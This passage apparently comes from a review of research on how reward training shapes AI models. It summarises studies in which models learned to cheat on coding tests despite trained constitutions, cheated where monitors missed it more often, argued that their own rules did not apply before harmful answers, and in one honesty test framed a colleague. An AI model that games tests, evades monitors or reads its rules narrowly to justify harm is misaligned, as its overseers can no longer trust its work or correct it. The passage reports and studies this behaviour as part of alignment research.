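If the model's existing concepts matter this much, developers might protect it by giving it good values before reward training begins. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b. They wrote short constitutions with rules such as being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They taught the model these rules through documents, example answers and rewards from a judge that checked whether it followed them. Then they trained it on coding tasks where cheating through loopholes earned reward.

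The original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of programming problems that no honest solution could pass. The models with a constitution learned to cheat as well. Mixing more questions about the constitution into the training didn't help, perhaps because these were single questions and the coding tasks took many steps. On simple writing tasks, however, the models with a constitution cheated about half as often as the original model after the same coding training, so their character kept some influence outside the kind of task that was rewarded.

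On one of two coding benchmarks, monitoring programs also missed more of the trained models' hacks than of the original model's, apparently because the trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to spot.

The constitution also influenced how the models justified themselves. In a separate experiment that rewarded answers to harmful requests, the models with a constitution argued that their rules didn't apply before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. The reasons each constitution gave for the rules made little difference to how often the models broke them or to their excuses. So the models seem to have remembered their rules and learned to read them narrowly.

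### Narrow habits and broad misbehavior

A model that learns one bad habit sometimes starts to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and said that AIs should enslave people. Anthropic later reported that models could also become broadly misaligned after learning to hack their rewards in real training environments.

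In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They used a simple reward, mostly for passing tests and partly for using the right format. The models regularly learned to exploit loopholes in the tests, even when their prompts described the loopholes and asked them not to use them. Wider misbehavior was much less consistent. Two runs of Olmo-7B that differed only in their random seed both learned to cheat, but in a test of honesty, one framed a colleague in 65% of trials and the other in 39%.

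Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehavior in their models, although gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Both of their base models did become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples. The difference may come from the variety of loopholes, the training method or the models' earlier safety training, but nobody has isolated the cause.

When misbehavior does spread, one explanation is that a generally bad character is easier for the network to learn than a bad habit with limits. A pretrained model already has a representation of malicious people. Suppose specifying that the model should act like one takes 50 bits, and adding "but only when writing code" takes another 100. If all the training examples involve code, both rules fit them equally well, and simplicity bias favors the shorter, broader rule, as it can favor walls over coins. Ordinary conversations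 in the training data would favor the narrow rule, because the broad one doesn't fit them.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule while training a model on one narrow task. They were looking for a narrow solution, a version of the model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. This fits the idea that narrow solutions are harder to reach, but a search with a few schedules can't rule them out.

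Other experiments suggest that the broad character may be less stable than this explanation implies. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first found that a handful of good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model permanently, but this result depended largely on the lengths of the answers in the training data. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly switch the models between behaving badly and behaving well.

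More usefully for a forecaster, Zhang and colleagues could also predict how well a model would behave on each test question after the narrow training. They based the prediction on how the model's network responded to that question before the training, so it drew on what the model had already learned. It needed no description of a reward, because this training didn't use one.
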